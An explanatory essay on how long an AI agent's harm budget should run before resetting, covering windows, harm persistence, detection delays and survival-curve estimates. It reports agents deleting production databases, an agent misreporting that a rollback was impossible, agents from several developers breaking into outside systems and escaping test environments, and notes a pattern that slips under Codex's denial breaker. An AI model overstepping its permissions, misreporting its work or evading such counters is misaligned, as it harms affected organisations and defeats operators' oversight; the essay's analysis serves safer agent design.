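# How long an AI agent's harm budget should run before it resets

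## What a budget window measures and what a reset forgets

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to choose actions as well as words. Given a task, it calls other software to do things like look up or change a record, send a message, or place an order. According to *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026), groups of agents now "move money, deploy code, delete data, and disclose information". Since no person can watch every step, an operator may give an agent a harm budget, which is a running total of the harm or risk its actions cause, with a cap at which it must stop or ask. The total covers some period, perhaps a day or a single task, and then resets to zero, although the harm itself may last much longer.

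Suppose an operator allows an agent 10 units of harm a day. A unit could be one wrong entry in a customer's bill, which an audit corrects after 30 days. If the agent makes 10 wrong entries every day, it never exceeds its budget, and the counter resets to zero each midnight. But the earlier errors remain in the bills. There are 20 uncorrected entries at the end of the second day and 300 at the end of the thirtieth. The total then stays at 300, because each day the audit corrects 10 old errors and the agent makes 10 new ones.

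### Why many small actions need one account

The simplest safeguard is a limit on each action, but it fails when harmless-looking actions add up. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulate a firm with fifty purchasing agents. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and the firm is willing to have $250,000 at risk over a trading day. A supplier's price alert then gives all fifty agents a good reason to buy at once. Every order passes its check, yet the firm exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. The simulation used assumed prices and recovery rates, so the 2.4 is not a forecast for a real firm. The underlying problem doesn't depend on those assumptions, because a check on one order doesn't track the total.

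A single agent can produce the same problem over a long task. *DreamGuard* (2026), a design for software that checks an agent's actions before they run, sets out a separate class of risk for actions that look benign on their own but contribute to a hazardous outcome as the steps accumulate. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) tracks this accumulation explicitly. Its system adds up a safety cost over one workflow and, before each step, estimates the risk of an unusually bad outcome. If the estimate is below the remaining budget, the step runs. If it equals the remaining budget, the step runs and the workflow then stops. If it exceeds the remaining budget, the agent must propose a different action, which faces the same check.

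### The terms

A *charge* is the amount entered in the budget for one action or its consequences. Setting it is harder than counting actions. In the purchasing example, a cancelled draft order leaves almost no loss, while a signed long-term contract may leave a great deal. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore charge each action the loss that remains after all possible refunds, repairs and revocations. They estimate that loss cautiously over a chosen horizon, using in the simulation a level that 95 per cent of outcomes stay below. The *cap*, written B, is the largest total of charges that the budget allows at one time. In the billing example, it is 10 units.

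The *window*, W, is the period over which charges are added up. A *fixed window* starts and ends at set times, and the total returns to zero at each boundary. A *rolling window* always covers the most recent period of length W, so each charge drops out when it reaches age W. The difference matters most around the boundary. Under a fixed daily window, an agent can cause 10 units of harm at five to midnight and 10 more at five past without a breach. A rolling 24-hour window blocks the second 10 until the following evening. But it does not help with the billing errors, because the agent can still cause 10 units of harm every 24 hours, and the number of uncorrected entries still climbs to 300.

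A budget can also let charges fade instead of dropping them all at once. Its *half-life*, h, is the time in which a charge loses half its weight. With a half-life of 30 days, a charge of 10 units counts as 5 after 30 days and 2.5 after 60. A *reset* sets the whole total to zero at once, either at a set time or when a task ends, without changing anything in the world outside the record.

The remaining terms describe the harm rather than the counter. *Persistence*, D, is the time from the harmful act to the end of the harm, including any time before somebody notices. *Outstanding harm* is all the harm caused so far that has not ended. The *harm limit*, L, is the most outstanding harm the operator is willing to accept at once. In the billing example, D is 30 days and outstanding harm reaches 300 units. Outstanding harm commonly reaches a level the operator never chose when, as here, the operator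 has never stated L.

### Speed and amount

A cap of 10 units a day limits how fast the agent may cause harm. A daily counter tracks how much harm is outstanding only when each harm ends before the day does. The table compares two agents with the same budget. Both cause 10 units of harm at noon every day for 30 days, and then the operator switches them off. Each harm from the first agent lasts six hours, like a wrong price that stays on a web page until the evening update, while each harm from the second lasts 30 days.

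| Midnight after day | Charges that day | Counter just after midnight | Outstanding, if harm lasts 6 hours | Outstanding, if harm lasts 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 290 |
| 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two agents' budget logs are identical. The zero at midnight is correct for the six-hour harm, but for the 30-day harm it is wrong every night until the last of the harm ends, a month after the agent stops working. If the second agent's operator had set a harm limit of 50 units, the agent would have passed it at noon on the sixth day without the budget showing it.

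An operator could keep the daily window and lower the cap. At one unit a day, outstanding harm would level off at 30 units. But the operator would need to know that each unit lasts 30 days to choose that cap, and the agent would have to stop after a single error on any day. A daily window can still catch a sudden run of errors within hours, even when the harm is long-lasting, but it doesn't measure how much harm is still outstanding.

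Mohammadi and Bindschaedler let whoever sets the budget choose the length of the window, and remark that "short windows bound bursts, longer windows bound campaigns". This guidance concerns the pace of losses, whether many come at once or in a long series. In their design, the horizon of the charge accounts for how long each loss lasts, but they give no method for deriving a window from that horizon.

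### Limits in use in 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI, Cloudflare and Coinbase all ship counters that add up refusals or money and stop or restrict an agent at a cap. Each counter runs for a task, a billing cycle or a calendar period, and none of the four companies says it based that period on how long harm lasts.

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programming work. In its auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user and blocks those it judges irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent falls back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Users cannot change either number, according to Anthropic's documentation. The session total resets to zero only when the total itself triggers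 a fallback. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. In an unattended run, the agent keeps working after it reaches the threshold, but the blocked action does not happen.

Blocked actions are an odd measure of harm, because they cause none. Harm comes from actions that the classifier allows, and those don't change the count. In a test with 1,053 paid programmers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The programmers refused it 143 times, and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. The classifier did far better than the programmers, but it still missed 116 dangerous commands, which would have added nothing to the count. The thresholds make more sense as a test for whether an agent is stuck. Anthropic describes the fallback as the step for when the agent cannot make progress, and its documentation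 says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

Anthropic does grade harm elsewhere. To compare auto mode with manual approval, it had a model re-grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged. The scale runs from 0 to 10 and combines severity with reversibility. A 0 is a fully reversible change in the local workspace, a 7 is damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. Among the flagged auto-mode sessions, 2.4 per cent contained an action graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for. As described, the scale does not include how long the harm lasts, so deleted rows restored from a backup within an hour could get the same grade as rows that stay missing for a month. The grades were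 used only for this comparison and do not feed into the counter.

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a similar breaker with a shorter period. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer agent that rules on requests to go beyond the sandbox, the closed-off area in which Codex normally works. Codex interrupts the current turn (its work on one user request) after three denials in a row or ten denials among the last 50 reviews in that turn. The second rule uses a true rolling window, but the window is measured in reviews, and 50 reviews may take minutes or hours. Any outcome other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials. An agent denied at every sixth review would therefore never trip either rule, since no stretch of 50 reviews would contain more than nine denials. Routine actions inside the sandbox never reach the reviewer. OpenAI says the breaker is meant to keep the agent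 from repeatedly trying to get past the boundary, and a window of one turn seems reasonable for that.

Cloudflare (2026) introduced dollar spending limits in its AI Gateway, a service that sits between a company's software and its language model providers, to address AI bills that nobody could explain. The customer chooses a daily, weekly or monthly window, which can be rolling or fixed. Fixed windows reset at midnight, on Monday or on the first of the month. According to Cloudflare's *Spend limits*, a customer can give every agent its own budget, and at the cap the gateway blocks further requests until the window resets, unless the customer has arranged for a cheaper model to take over. The gateway records the cost of a request only after the request has finished, so a burst of simultaneous requests can briefly exceed the cap. MLflow, a platform for managing machine-learning work, also resets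 its budgets at midnight, on Sundays or on the first of the month. These periods are sensible for billing, but the price of a model's reply does not indicate what the reply could cause, since a one-cent reply can contain the command that deletes a customer table.

The limits at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, are more closely tied to harm, because the agent can lose the user's money. Users who connect an agent to their account can set two caps in dollars, one for each order and one for all orders in the last 24 hours, and Coinbase refuses any order that would exceed either. If the user sets no limits, orders have no cap. The caps measure trading volume rather than loss, so a $100 order uses up $100 whether the purchase later doubles in value or becomes worthless. After 24 hours the order no longer counts, even if the user still holds the asset and its price is still falling. Neither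 cap applies to some actions, including closing a position and moving funds between the user's own portfolios. Small payments for market data have a separate limit of 5 USDC (a digital token pegged to the dollar) per payment and are irreversible once settled.

Another Coinbase control has no window. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reported on 11 November that users can set a percentage loss for a portfolio at which the agent stops placing trades. The Paypers gives 5 per cent as an example. After the agent stops, trading stays off until the user turns it back on in the Coinbase app. Of all these controls, this one comes nearest to measuring outstanding harm, because a loss shows in the portfolio's value for as long as it lasts. But it also counts market falls that the agent didn't cause, and the user can restart trading before the loss is recovered.

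## Estimating how long each kind of harm lasts

An agent that emails suppliers, edits a database and pays invoices can cause harms that last an hour, a month or several years, so a single duration for the whole agent would be wrong for most of them. The operator needs to estimate persistence, D, for each kind of harm. This takes four steps: listing the harms the agent could cause, choosing an observable end point for each, collecting the start and end dates of past incidents, and using those dates to work out the distribution of durations.

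The list of possible harms can start from the agent's permissions, because an agent without access to email cannot send a mistaken one. Records of other agents' failures help to fill the gaps. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) holds 487 records of agent failures disclosed between 2022 and 2026, and marks whether anyone suffered a consequence. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. That kind of leak belongs on the list, but this case provides no duration to record because nobody documented harm to a customer.

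The end point should be an event with a date, which someone can check without relying on the agent. "The provider rejects the old key" is a usable end point. "The leak has been dealt with" is not, and a closed support ticket only shows that somebody closed the ticket. Persistence up to the end point has three parts:

D = detection delay (T) + repair time + after-effect time

The detection delay runs from the harmful act until somebody notices it. Repair time runs from then until the operator has undone whatever can be undone, and after-effect time covers any harm that remains after that. It's best to record and add up all three for each incident. Adding the median delay to the median repair time usually gives the wrong median for their total, because the incident that took longest to notice may not be the one that took longest to repair.

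One action can also cause several harms that last for different lengths of time, and each harm needs its own entry. For example, deleting a customer database takes a website down, loses the latest orders and leaves the accounts department with payments it can't match to customers.

### Deleted data and degraded services

On 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to change a website when the agent destroyed the servers and database of DataTalks.Club. The teaching platform held two and a half years of students' coursework. According to *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, from his newsletter alexeyondata, the agent ran the command at about 11 p.m. Grigorev soon saw that the platform was down and that the backups he could see were gone too. He upgraded to a faster support contract around midnight, and half an hour later Amazon's staff confirmed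 that they had a copy he couldn't see. The platform came back at about 10 p.m. the next day. Fortune (2026) also reported the deletion and the recovery.

Detection therefore took minutes and repair took most of a day. The after-effects are less clear. The regular backup ran at 2 a.m., 21 hours before the deletion. If Amazon restored that copy, anything students submitted in between would have been missing, but Grigorev does not mention any such loss. He says the support contract adds about 10 per cent to his cloud bill.

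Restoring a database from a backup recovers only the data it held when the backup was made. An online shop would still be missing the orders placed after that, as well as the orders customers took elsewhere during the outage. Harm from deleted data ends when every record that should exist is present and correct. Harm from degraded service ends when the service works normally again and the backlog is gone.

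In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, in a single call that took nine seconds. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, says he alerted the hosting provider, Railway, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then he had restored a three-month-old backup so the rental firms could work again, but renters had been arriving to collect cars with no booking on record. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of PocketOS's newer customers were still paying for accounts that no longer existed, and he expected the billing work to take weeks.

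Railway then recovered the database. Abdelwahab, writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer was "back up with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* reported the recovery the same week the loss became news. Crane's estimate of weeks predates the recovery, so the billing work may have taken less time. But recovering the data could not undo the disruption to the rental firms on Saturday morning, and any bookings entered in the meantime would have needed merging with the old ones.

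*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares these two cases with a deletion by Replit's agent in July 2025, in which the agent wrongly told the user that a rollback was impossible. In all three, the data survived in a layer that the agent could not reach. The repair time depended on which layer that was and how quickly someone could get to it, so an operator whose only backups are within the agent's permissions should not expect to recover in a day.

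In another case, Claude deleted law professor William Baude's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, but he recovered the files from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who lost 48,218 working files, along with the stored history that could have rebuilt them, and had no separate copy. The article gives no sign that the files were ever recovered, but it is weak evidence because it relies on a Reddit post that the poster has since deleted.

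*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) graded a less hand-picked set of cases, 128 public reports of people using the recovery features of agent software, such as undo and resuming from a saved state. Of these, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure. Users have little reason to write about an undo that worked, so the real success rate is probably higher. Still, none of the 26 coding tools in the study offered a way to compensate for effects outside the tool, which tend to outlast a repair.

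Repair times also go out of date. Grigorev now has a program that builds a fresh copy of the database from the backup every night, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and Railway now lets customers undo deletions made through its API for 48 hours. A similar loss in either case might now take less than an hour to repair. An operator who makes a change like these should stop using the old repair times. Restoring a copy as a rehearsal measures the repair part of D without waiting for an accident.

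### Exposed credentials

A credential is a password, key or token that gives a program access to a system. An agent can expose one by including it in code it publishes. Anyone who has copied the credential can still use it after the file is deleted. The exposure ends when the credential expires or someone revokes it, because the system then stops accepting it. Any data that an intruder has already read remains compromised.

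The longest series of measurements comes from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked credentials, so it benefits commercially when leaks last for years, but its method is fairly simple. The company scans public code on GitHub, confirms which leaked credentials still work, and tests them again later. Of the credentials it confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70 per cent still worked in January 2025 and over 64 per cent in January 2026.

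GitGuardian also found that 66 per cent of the credentials from 2023 were still valid, as were 70 per cent of those from 2024 and 77 per cent of those from 2025. Together with the 2022 figure, these suggest that owners revoke about a quarter of leaked credentials fairly soon and the rest very slowly. The median credential stays valid for longer than the period the data cover. If the 2022 group kept shrinking as it did between the last two tests, half of it would still work until late 2028, roughly six years after the leak, but two readings are weak evidence for that projection.

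The figures probably overstate how long leaked credentials stay valid for a well-run operator. The group excludes any credential revoked before GitGuardian first tested it, and people, not agents, caused most of the leaks. According to GitGuardian, owners don't revoke credentials because they have been copied into build systems, containers and other teams' code, and replacing one may break something. An operator avoids that problem if it gives its agent keys that expire after an hour, and it can use one hour as its estimate provided that it has tested the expiry. An operator that issues permanent keys should plan on years unless its own revocation records show a shorter time.

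### Faulty code

The harm from a defect continues after a programmer fixes the source code, at least until the corrected version reaches every machine that runs the program and somebody corrects what the faulty version produced. If a program sends out wrong bills on Monday and a programmer fixes the code on Tuesday, Monday's bills still need correcting.

Research on AI-written code measures how long defects last, which is only part of how long their harm lasts. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) traced 464,900 issues that AI tools had introduced into public software projects and found 22.7 per cent of them still present in the latest version. The share was 21.3 per cent for issues less than three months old and 22.8 per cent for those more than nine months old. The median life of an issue in the newest group must be under three months, since nearly four-fifths of them were already gone. The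 similar shares among older issues suggest that an issue which survives the first months may stay for a long time, although the age groups come from different months and possibly from different mixes of tools.

Most of these issues do no direct harm. About 89 per cent of the introduced issues that the study found were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make a program harder to maintain. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, the automatic label for whether an issue had survived was right 84.8 per cent of the time. In one case, a maintainer removed an unused variable the next day. An undefined variable that made part of a tool called Firecrawl fail lasted 42 days. A web request without a time limit, which an agent added in December 2024, was still there when the researchers looked.

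*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) comes closer to measuring harm by counting fixes that correct a specific earlier change. The researchers followed 4,505 code contributions from agents for 30 days after projects accepted them. Of these, 203 (4.5 per cent) received a verified fix, and half of the fixes came in the first week. Planning on a week would be a mistake, because the researchers stopped looking at day 30, so a defect like Firecrawl's would have counted as unfixed, and nobody knows how many of the remaining contributions had unnoticed defects.

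Some bugs may cause harm for many years. *PROBE* (2026) estimates that, at the current pace of fixes, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs that coding agents report would remain unfixed for at least ten years. This figure is an extrapolation, and it covers software in general rather than AI-written code. Many of the bugs may also never affect a user, and an operator can exclude those by measuring duration only from when a defect first produces a wrong result.

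### Sent messages and mistaken payments

The harm from a mistaken message can continue after the message is deleted, because the recipient may remember it or have acted on it. Someone who has read that a delivery will come on Thursday may already have booked a lorry. The harm ends when the recipient has confirmed the correction and has either reversed any decision based on the error or borne all its consequences. If the recipient forwarded the message, the same applies to everyone who received it. If the message disclosed something confidential, the harm may never end.

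There seem to be no published measurements of how long the harm from agents' mistaken messages lasts. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classes sending communications as irreversible, along with starting financial transactions and deleting or overwriting data, but gives no durations. Durations can't be inferred reliably from that label, since Grigorev's deleted database was restored within a day. An operator can instead sample its own corrected messages, measure the time from sending to the recipient's confirmation as a first end point, and ask what the recipient did in the meantime. Until it has such a sample, it can use the last date on which someone could act on the message as a cautious figure. For a wrong price in a quotation, that would be the day the offer expires plus the time needed to settle any orders placed at that price.

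A mistaken payment has better records, since the bank account shows the day the money left and the day it returned. The money's return ends the repair, but the harm can last longer. If the mistake emptied an account and a payment to a supplier then bounced, the harm lasts until the operator has paid the supplier's invoice and any late fee. Writing off the loss doesn't end the harm either, because the money is still gone. There are no published durations for this kind of harm either, apart from Crane's guess of weeks to sort out his customers' billing.

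### Keeping open incidents in the estimate

Some incidents on the list will not have ended yet. In October 2026, a few weeks before broadcast, the finished edit of a Swedish television series, *The Challenge Sverige*, disappeared from a production server, reportedly deleted by an AI agent. The broadcaster, TV4, attributed the loss to "the human factor" and a failed backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The raw footage survived, so the producers can edit the season again. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* says that the premiere has moved from 22 November to an unspecified date in 2027. If the harm ends when the series airs, it will last at least two months, but its full length is unknown.

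Leaving out incidents that are still open makes the estimate too short, because long incidents are the most likely to be open on any given day. Data from *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) show how large the error can be. The study followed 648,959 lines of code, some from agents and some from people, until somebody changed each line or until the end of 2025. Among the lines that changed, the median time to a change was about 40 days. But only 24 per cent of the lines from supervised assistants such as Copilot changed at all, as did 38 per cent of those from Devin, a more autonomous agent, and 34.5 per cent of those from people. Most lines had not changed, and every line had at least five months in which to change, so the median for all lines must be more than five months. A change need not repair anything, so neither median measures how long a harm lasts, but leaving out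 open cases shortens an estimate for harms in the same way.

A survival curve avoids the error by treating an open incident as having lasted at least as long as its present age. Suppose an operator has ten incidents of one kind. Seven have ended, after 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 14 and 30 days. Three are still open, at 4, 20 and 45 days. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, starts with all ten and recalculates the share still open at each duration when an incident ended. It multiplies the previous share by the fraction of incidents under observation that did not end that day. An open incident stays under observation up to its present age, then drops out without counting as ended.

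| Day | Incidents under observation | Ended that day | Estimated share still open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 58% |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 47% |
| 14 | 4 | 1 | 35% |
| 30 | 2 | 1 | 18% |

On day 5, for example, six incidents are under observation, because three have ended and one has been followed for only four days. Five of the six continue, so the share falls from 70 per cent to five-sixths of 70, or 58 per cent. The share first drops below half on day 8, so the median is 8 days.

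The method assumes that open incidents will end at the same rate as other incidents that have lasted as long. This assumption fails if staff stop following the difficult ones, or if the ticket system automatically closes every case after 30 days, because that records an end that didn't happen. An automatically closed case should be recorded as still open at the age it had reached when someone last checked it.

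### Median, mean or 90th percentile

The same ten incidents give quite different planning figures depending on how the operator treats the three open ones.

| Figure, in days | Open incidents left out | Open incidents treated as ending today | Survival curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Mean | 9 | 13.2 | at least 16.9 |
| 90th percentile | 30 | 30 | more than 45 |

The mean in the last column is the area under the curve up to day 45, the longest time observed. It would be higher if the curve continued past that day. The 90th percentile, the duration that only one incident in ten exceeds, has no upper bound yet because the estimated share of incidents still open never falls to 10 per cent.

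The median describes a typical incident but is a poor guide to when to stop counting one against the budget. In the example, 47 per cent of the harms are still open after 8 days. The mean is the right figure for the average amount of harm outstanding, which equals the harm caused per day multiplied by its mean duration, as in the billing example. But about a third of the incidents here last longer than the mean. The 90th percentile is the safest of the three for deciding how long an incident should count against the budget. If the curve has not reached it, the longest observed duration is a minimum.

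The 90th percentile of a harm's duration is also the hardest figure to estimate. With ten complete and independent incidents, there is a 35 per cent chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that none lasts longer than the true 90th percentile. It takes 29 incidents to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Few operators will have 29 incidents of one kind, so most may have to rely on rehearsals and outside data for some time.

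The operator must also decide whether to weight incidents equally or by size. Rahman and colleagues found that 38 per cent of Devin's lines changed if each contribution had equal weight, but only 24 per cent if each line did, because a single contribution supplied over 40 per cent of the lines. A budget adds up harm rather than incidents, so if large harms last longer than small ones, each incident should count in proportion to its charge. Otherwise the estimate will mostly describe the small ones.

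The table below gives starting values for operators that have no records of their own. None of the durations comes from a study designed to measure how long harm from agents lasts.

| Harm | Observable end | Measured duration | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed credential | The system rejects the credential | Over 64% still valid after about four years | Large repeated test by GitGuardian, a vendor; mostly human leaks |
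| Sent message | Recipients confirm the correction and have undone decisions based on the error | None published | Operator's own sample needed |
| Deleted data | Every record that should exist is present and correct | About a day at DataTalks.Club; over 30 hours but within days at PocketOS; some losses apparently permanent | A few first-hand accounts and press reports |
| Degraded service | Normal operation resumes and the backlog is gone | About a day at DataTalks.Club | One first-hand account |
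| Faulty code | The fix runs everywhere and its wrong outputs are corrected | Hours to 42 days in single cases; 22.7% of issues still present at the last check | Large studies, but of defects rather than harm, and mostly minor ones |
| Mistaken payment | The money is back and the costs it caused are settled | None published; weeks expected for billing at PocketOS | One forecast, by Crane |

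## Allowing for harm that is discovered late

If an operator counts harm against an agent's budget only once someone discovers it, the budget leaves out all the harm done during the detection delay, T.

Suppose an agent causes one unit of harm a day, and each harm is discovered 20 days later. The cap is 5 units in a rolling 30-day window. The count of discovered harm stays at zero for 20 days, then rises by one a day and reaches the cap on day 25. By then the agent has caused 25 units of harm, and the operator has discovered only 5 of them. Stopping the agent prevents further harm, but the other 20 units will come to light over the next 20 days, until day 45.

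The unseen amount follows the same rule as outstanding harm, with the mean delay in place of the mean duration:

unseen harm ≈ rate of harm × T

Lowering the cap to 1 unit hardly helps, because the agent would still cause 21 units of harm before stopping on day 21. If the delay were cut to two days and the cap left at its original level, the agent would stop on day 7, after causing 7 units.

### How late the intrusions of 2026 came to light

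In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each learned that agents in training or testing had entered other organisations' systems without permission. For a developer's own budget, the detection delay is the time between the act and the day the developer finds out. The affected organisation may find out much later, because it often depends on the developer to tell it.

| Case | Act | Developer learned of it | Affected organisation told | Public disclosure |
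|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June (UTC) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April, exact days unknown | 24 July | 27 July, except one it could not reach | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January, day unknown | August, day unknown | Date unknown | 9 September |
| Google, Gemini tests | May, days unknown | End of July | Date unknown | 18 September |

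The Medicare case has the fullest record because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June, Australian time (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). OpenAI's security team had documented the case by 12 August, 54 days later. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon, 84 days after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI has since apologised and accepted that it should have responded better (*How we will do better for Australia*, 2026).

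OpenAI's account of the damage also changed after the discovery. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials. In a statement on 28 September, summarised in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it listed credentials among the things the agent retrieved from Services Australia. An operator counting this harm against the agent's budget would have had to revise the amount within three weeks.

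Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the review began on 23 July, covered 141,006 test runs and had identified three incidents by the next day. The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for 85 to 114 days.

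In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that search had left out. The incident dated from January and had gone undetected for six to eight months. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the agent had viewed the personal information of one person connected with the affected organisation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar or worse severity.

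Google's dates are less precise. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that the intrusions happened in May, during tests run by the security firm Irregular. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of them at the end of July and felt they did not require public disclosure. Google confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal reported them. It says it has notified the three companies, but the date is unknown.

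Google also says Gemini stopped each intrusion by itself after recognising that the systems were real, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. If so, the evidence was already in the test records in May. Requiring the system to alert a person after any such stop might have cut the delay from about two months to a few hours.

The length of these delays seems to have depended mostly on when somebody looked. OpenAI and Anthropic both started their reviews because of the Hugging Face case, and without it the April incidents might still be unknown. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything themselves. Albanese said that Australia's investigation would ask why government systems had failed to detect the Medicare breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health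 portal* (2026). An operator that relied on complaints would have had nothing to charge to the budget for months. A weekly search of the agent's records would keep T to about a week for harms that the search can detect.

These few cases can't show how long such harm typically stays hidden, because the table leaves out intrusions that nobody has found. Figures for ordinary break-ins come from much larger samples. *M-Trends 2025*, from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, gives a median of 11 days from intrusion to detection, based on more than 450,000 hours of investigations in 2024. The median was 10 days when the organisation noticed the intrusion itself and 26 when an outsider reported it. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* gives a mean of 181 days to identify a breach and another 60 to contain it, based on 600 organisations breached between March 2024 and February 2025.

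The two figures differ so much partly because a few very long delays raise a mean far more than a median. Mandiant's cases also include ransomware attacks, in which the attackers soon announce themselves. The unseen-harm formula needs a mean, so using Mandiant's 11-day median would probably give too low a result. Neither report measures agents' mistakes, so an operator with its own discovery dates should use those.

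### When to enter the charge

Suppose an agent sends a wrong invoice on 1 March. The customer reports it on 21 March, and the harm ends on 31 March, totalling 5 units. The operator could count the expected harm against the budget when the agent sends the invoice and correct the figure later. If past audits show that 2 per cent of invoices are wrong and each wrong one does 5 units of harm, the expected harm is 0.1 units per invoice. Alternatively, the operator could wait for the customer's report and then count the full 5 units, dated either to the report or to the day the agent sent the invoice.

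| Method of charging | Before discovery | After discovery, one-day window | After discovery, rolling 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected amount at the act, corrected later | 0.1 while in the window | 0, unless the operator enters the correction as a new charge | 5 until 31 March |
| Full amount, dated to discovery | 0 | 5 on 21 March, then 0 | 5 until 20 April |
| Full amount, dated back to the act | 0 | 0 | 5 until 31 March |

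Back-dating charges the 5 units to the account for 1 March. With a one-day window, that account closed 20 days before the customer complained. The record is now accurate, but the agent can still cause new harm up to the full cap on 21 March. A back-dated charge limits the agent only if the window is longer than the detection delay, and only for the difference between the two. With the 30-day window, that is 10 days.

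A charge dated to discovery takes effect at once, but under a one-day window it is gone by the next day. Under the 30-day window, it expires 20 days later than a charge dated to the harm would. Dating charges to discovery also makes the counter depend on when audits happen. If an audit finds 40 old errors in one afternoon, the operator charges 200 units that day and the agent stops, even if a programmer fixed the cause weeks ago. Stopping may still be sensible until somebody has checked the fix. More seriously, an operator can keep the counter low by auditing less often.

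Until someone discovers harm, only the expected charge for each action limits the agent. If each invoice is charged 0.1 units and the cap is 10, the agent can send 100 invoices per window and must then stop or ask, whether or not a customer has complained. The operator raises an invoice's charge to 5 if it turns out to be wrong and lowers it to zero if an audit clears it. If the original charge has already left the window, the operator must apply the correction to the current window for it to have any effect.

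The harm recorded for an incident may need to be corrected more than once. In July Anthropic wrote that in the most serious of its first three incidents, Claude had obtained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that Claude had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Charging each action for its expected harm works poorly when losses are rare but very large. An action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing 1,000 units of harm gets a charge of 0.1. Under a cap of 10 units, the agent can take 100 such actions, yet a single bad outcome would cause 100 times the harm the cap allows. Charging for a high percentile of the possible losses doesn't solve this. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation charges the loss that 95 per cent of outcomes stay below, but that loss is zero for an action that is harmless 98 per cent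 of the time. Actions like these need a separate limit on the largest possible loss, or a person's approval each time.

The expected amount can also go out of date. If a model update triples the share of wrong invoices, each invoice still counts as 0.1 against the budget, and the first complaints about the new errors arrive about 20 days later. An operator could raise this amount after every update and lower it again once enough new invoices have been audited.

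### Estimating harm that nobody has reported

Insurers have the same problem with accidents that have not yet led to a claim. They call these losses "incurred but not reported" and set money aside for them. To estimate the amount, an insurer groups past claims by accident date and works out what share had arrived after one month, two months and so on. It then divides the number of claims known so far by the share that normally arrives by that stage.

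An agent's operator can do the same with harms. If 30 per cent of harms are normally known a week after the act and the operator knows of 6 from that week's work, the estimated total is 6 ÷ 0.30, or 20, so about 14 are still undiscovered.

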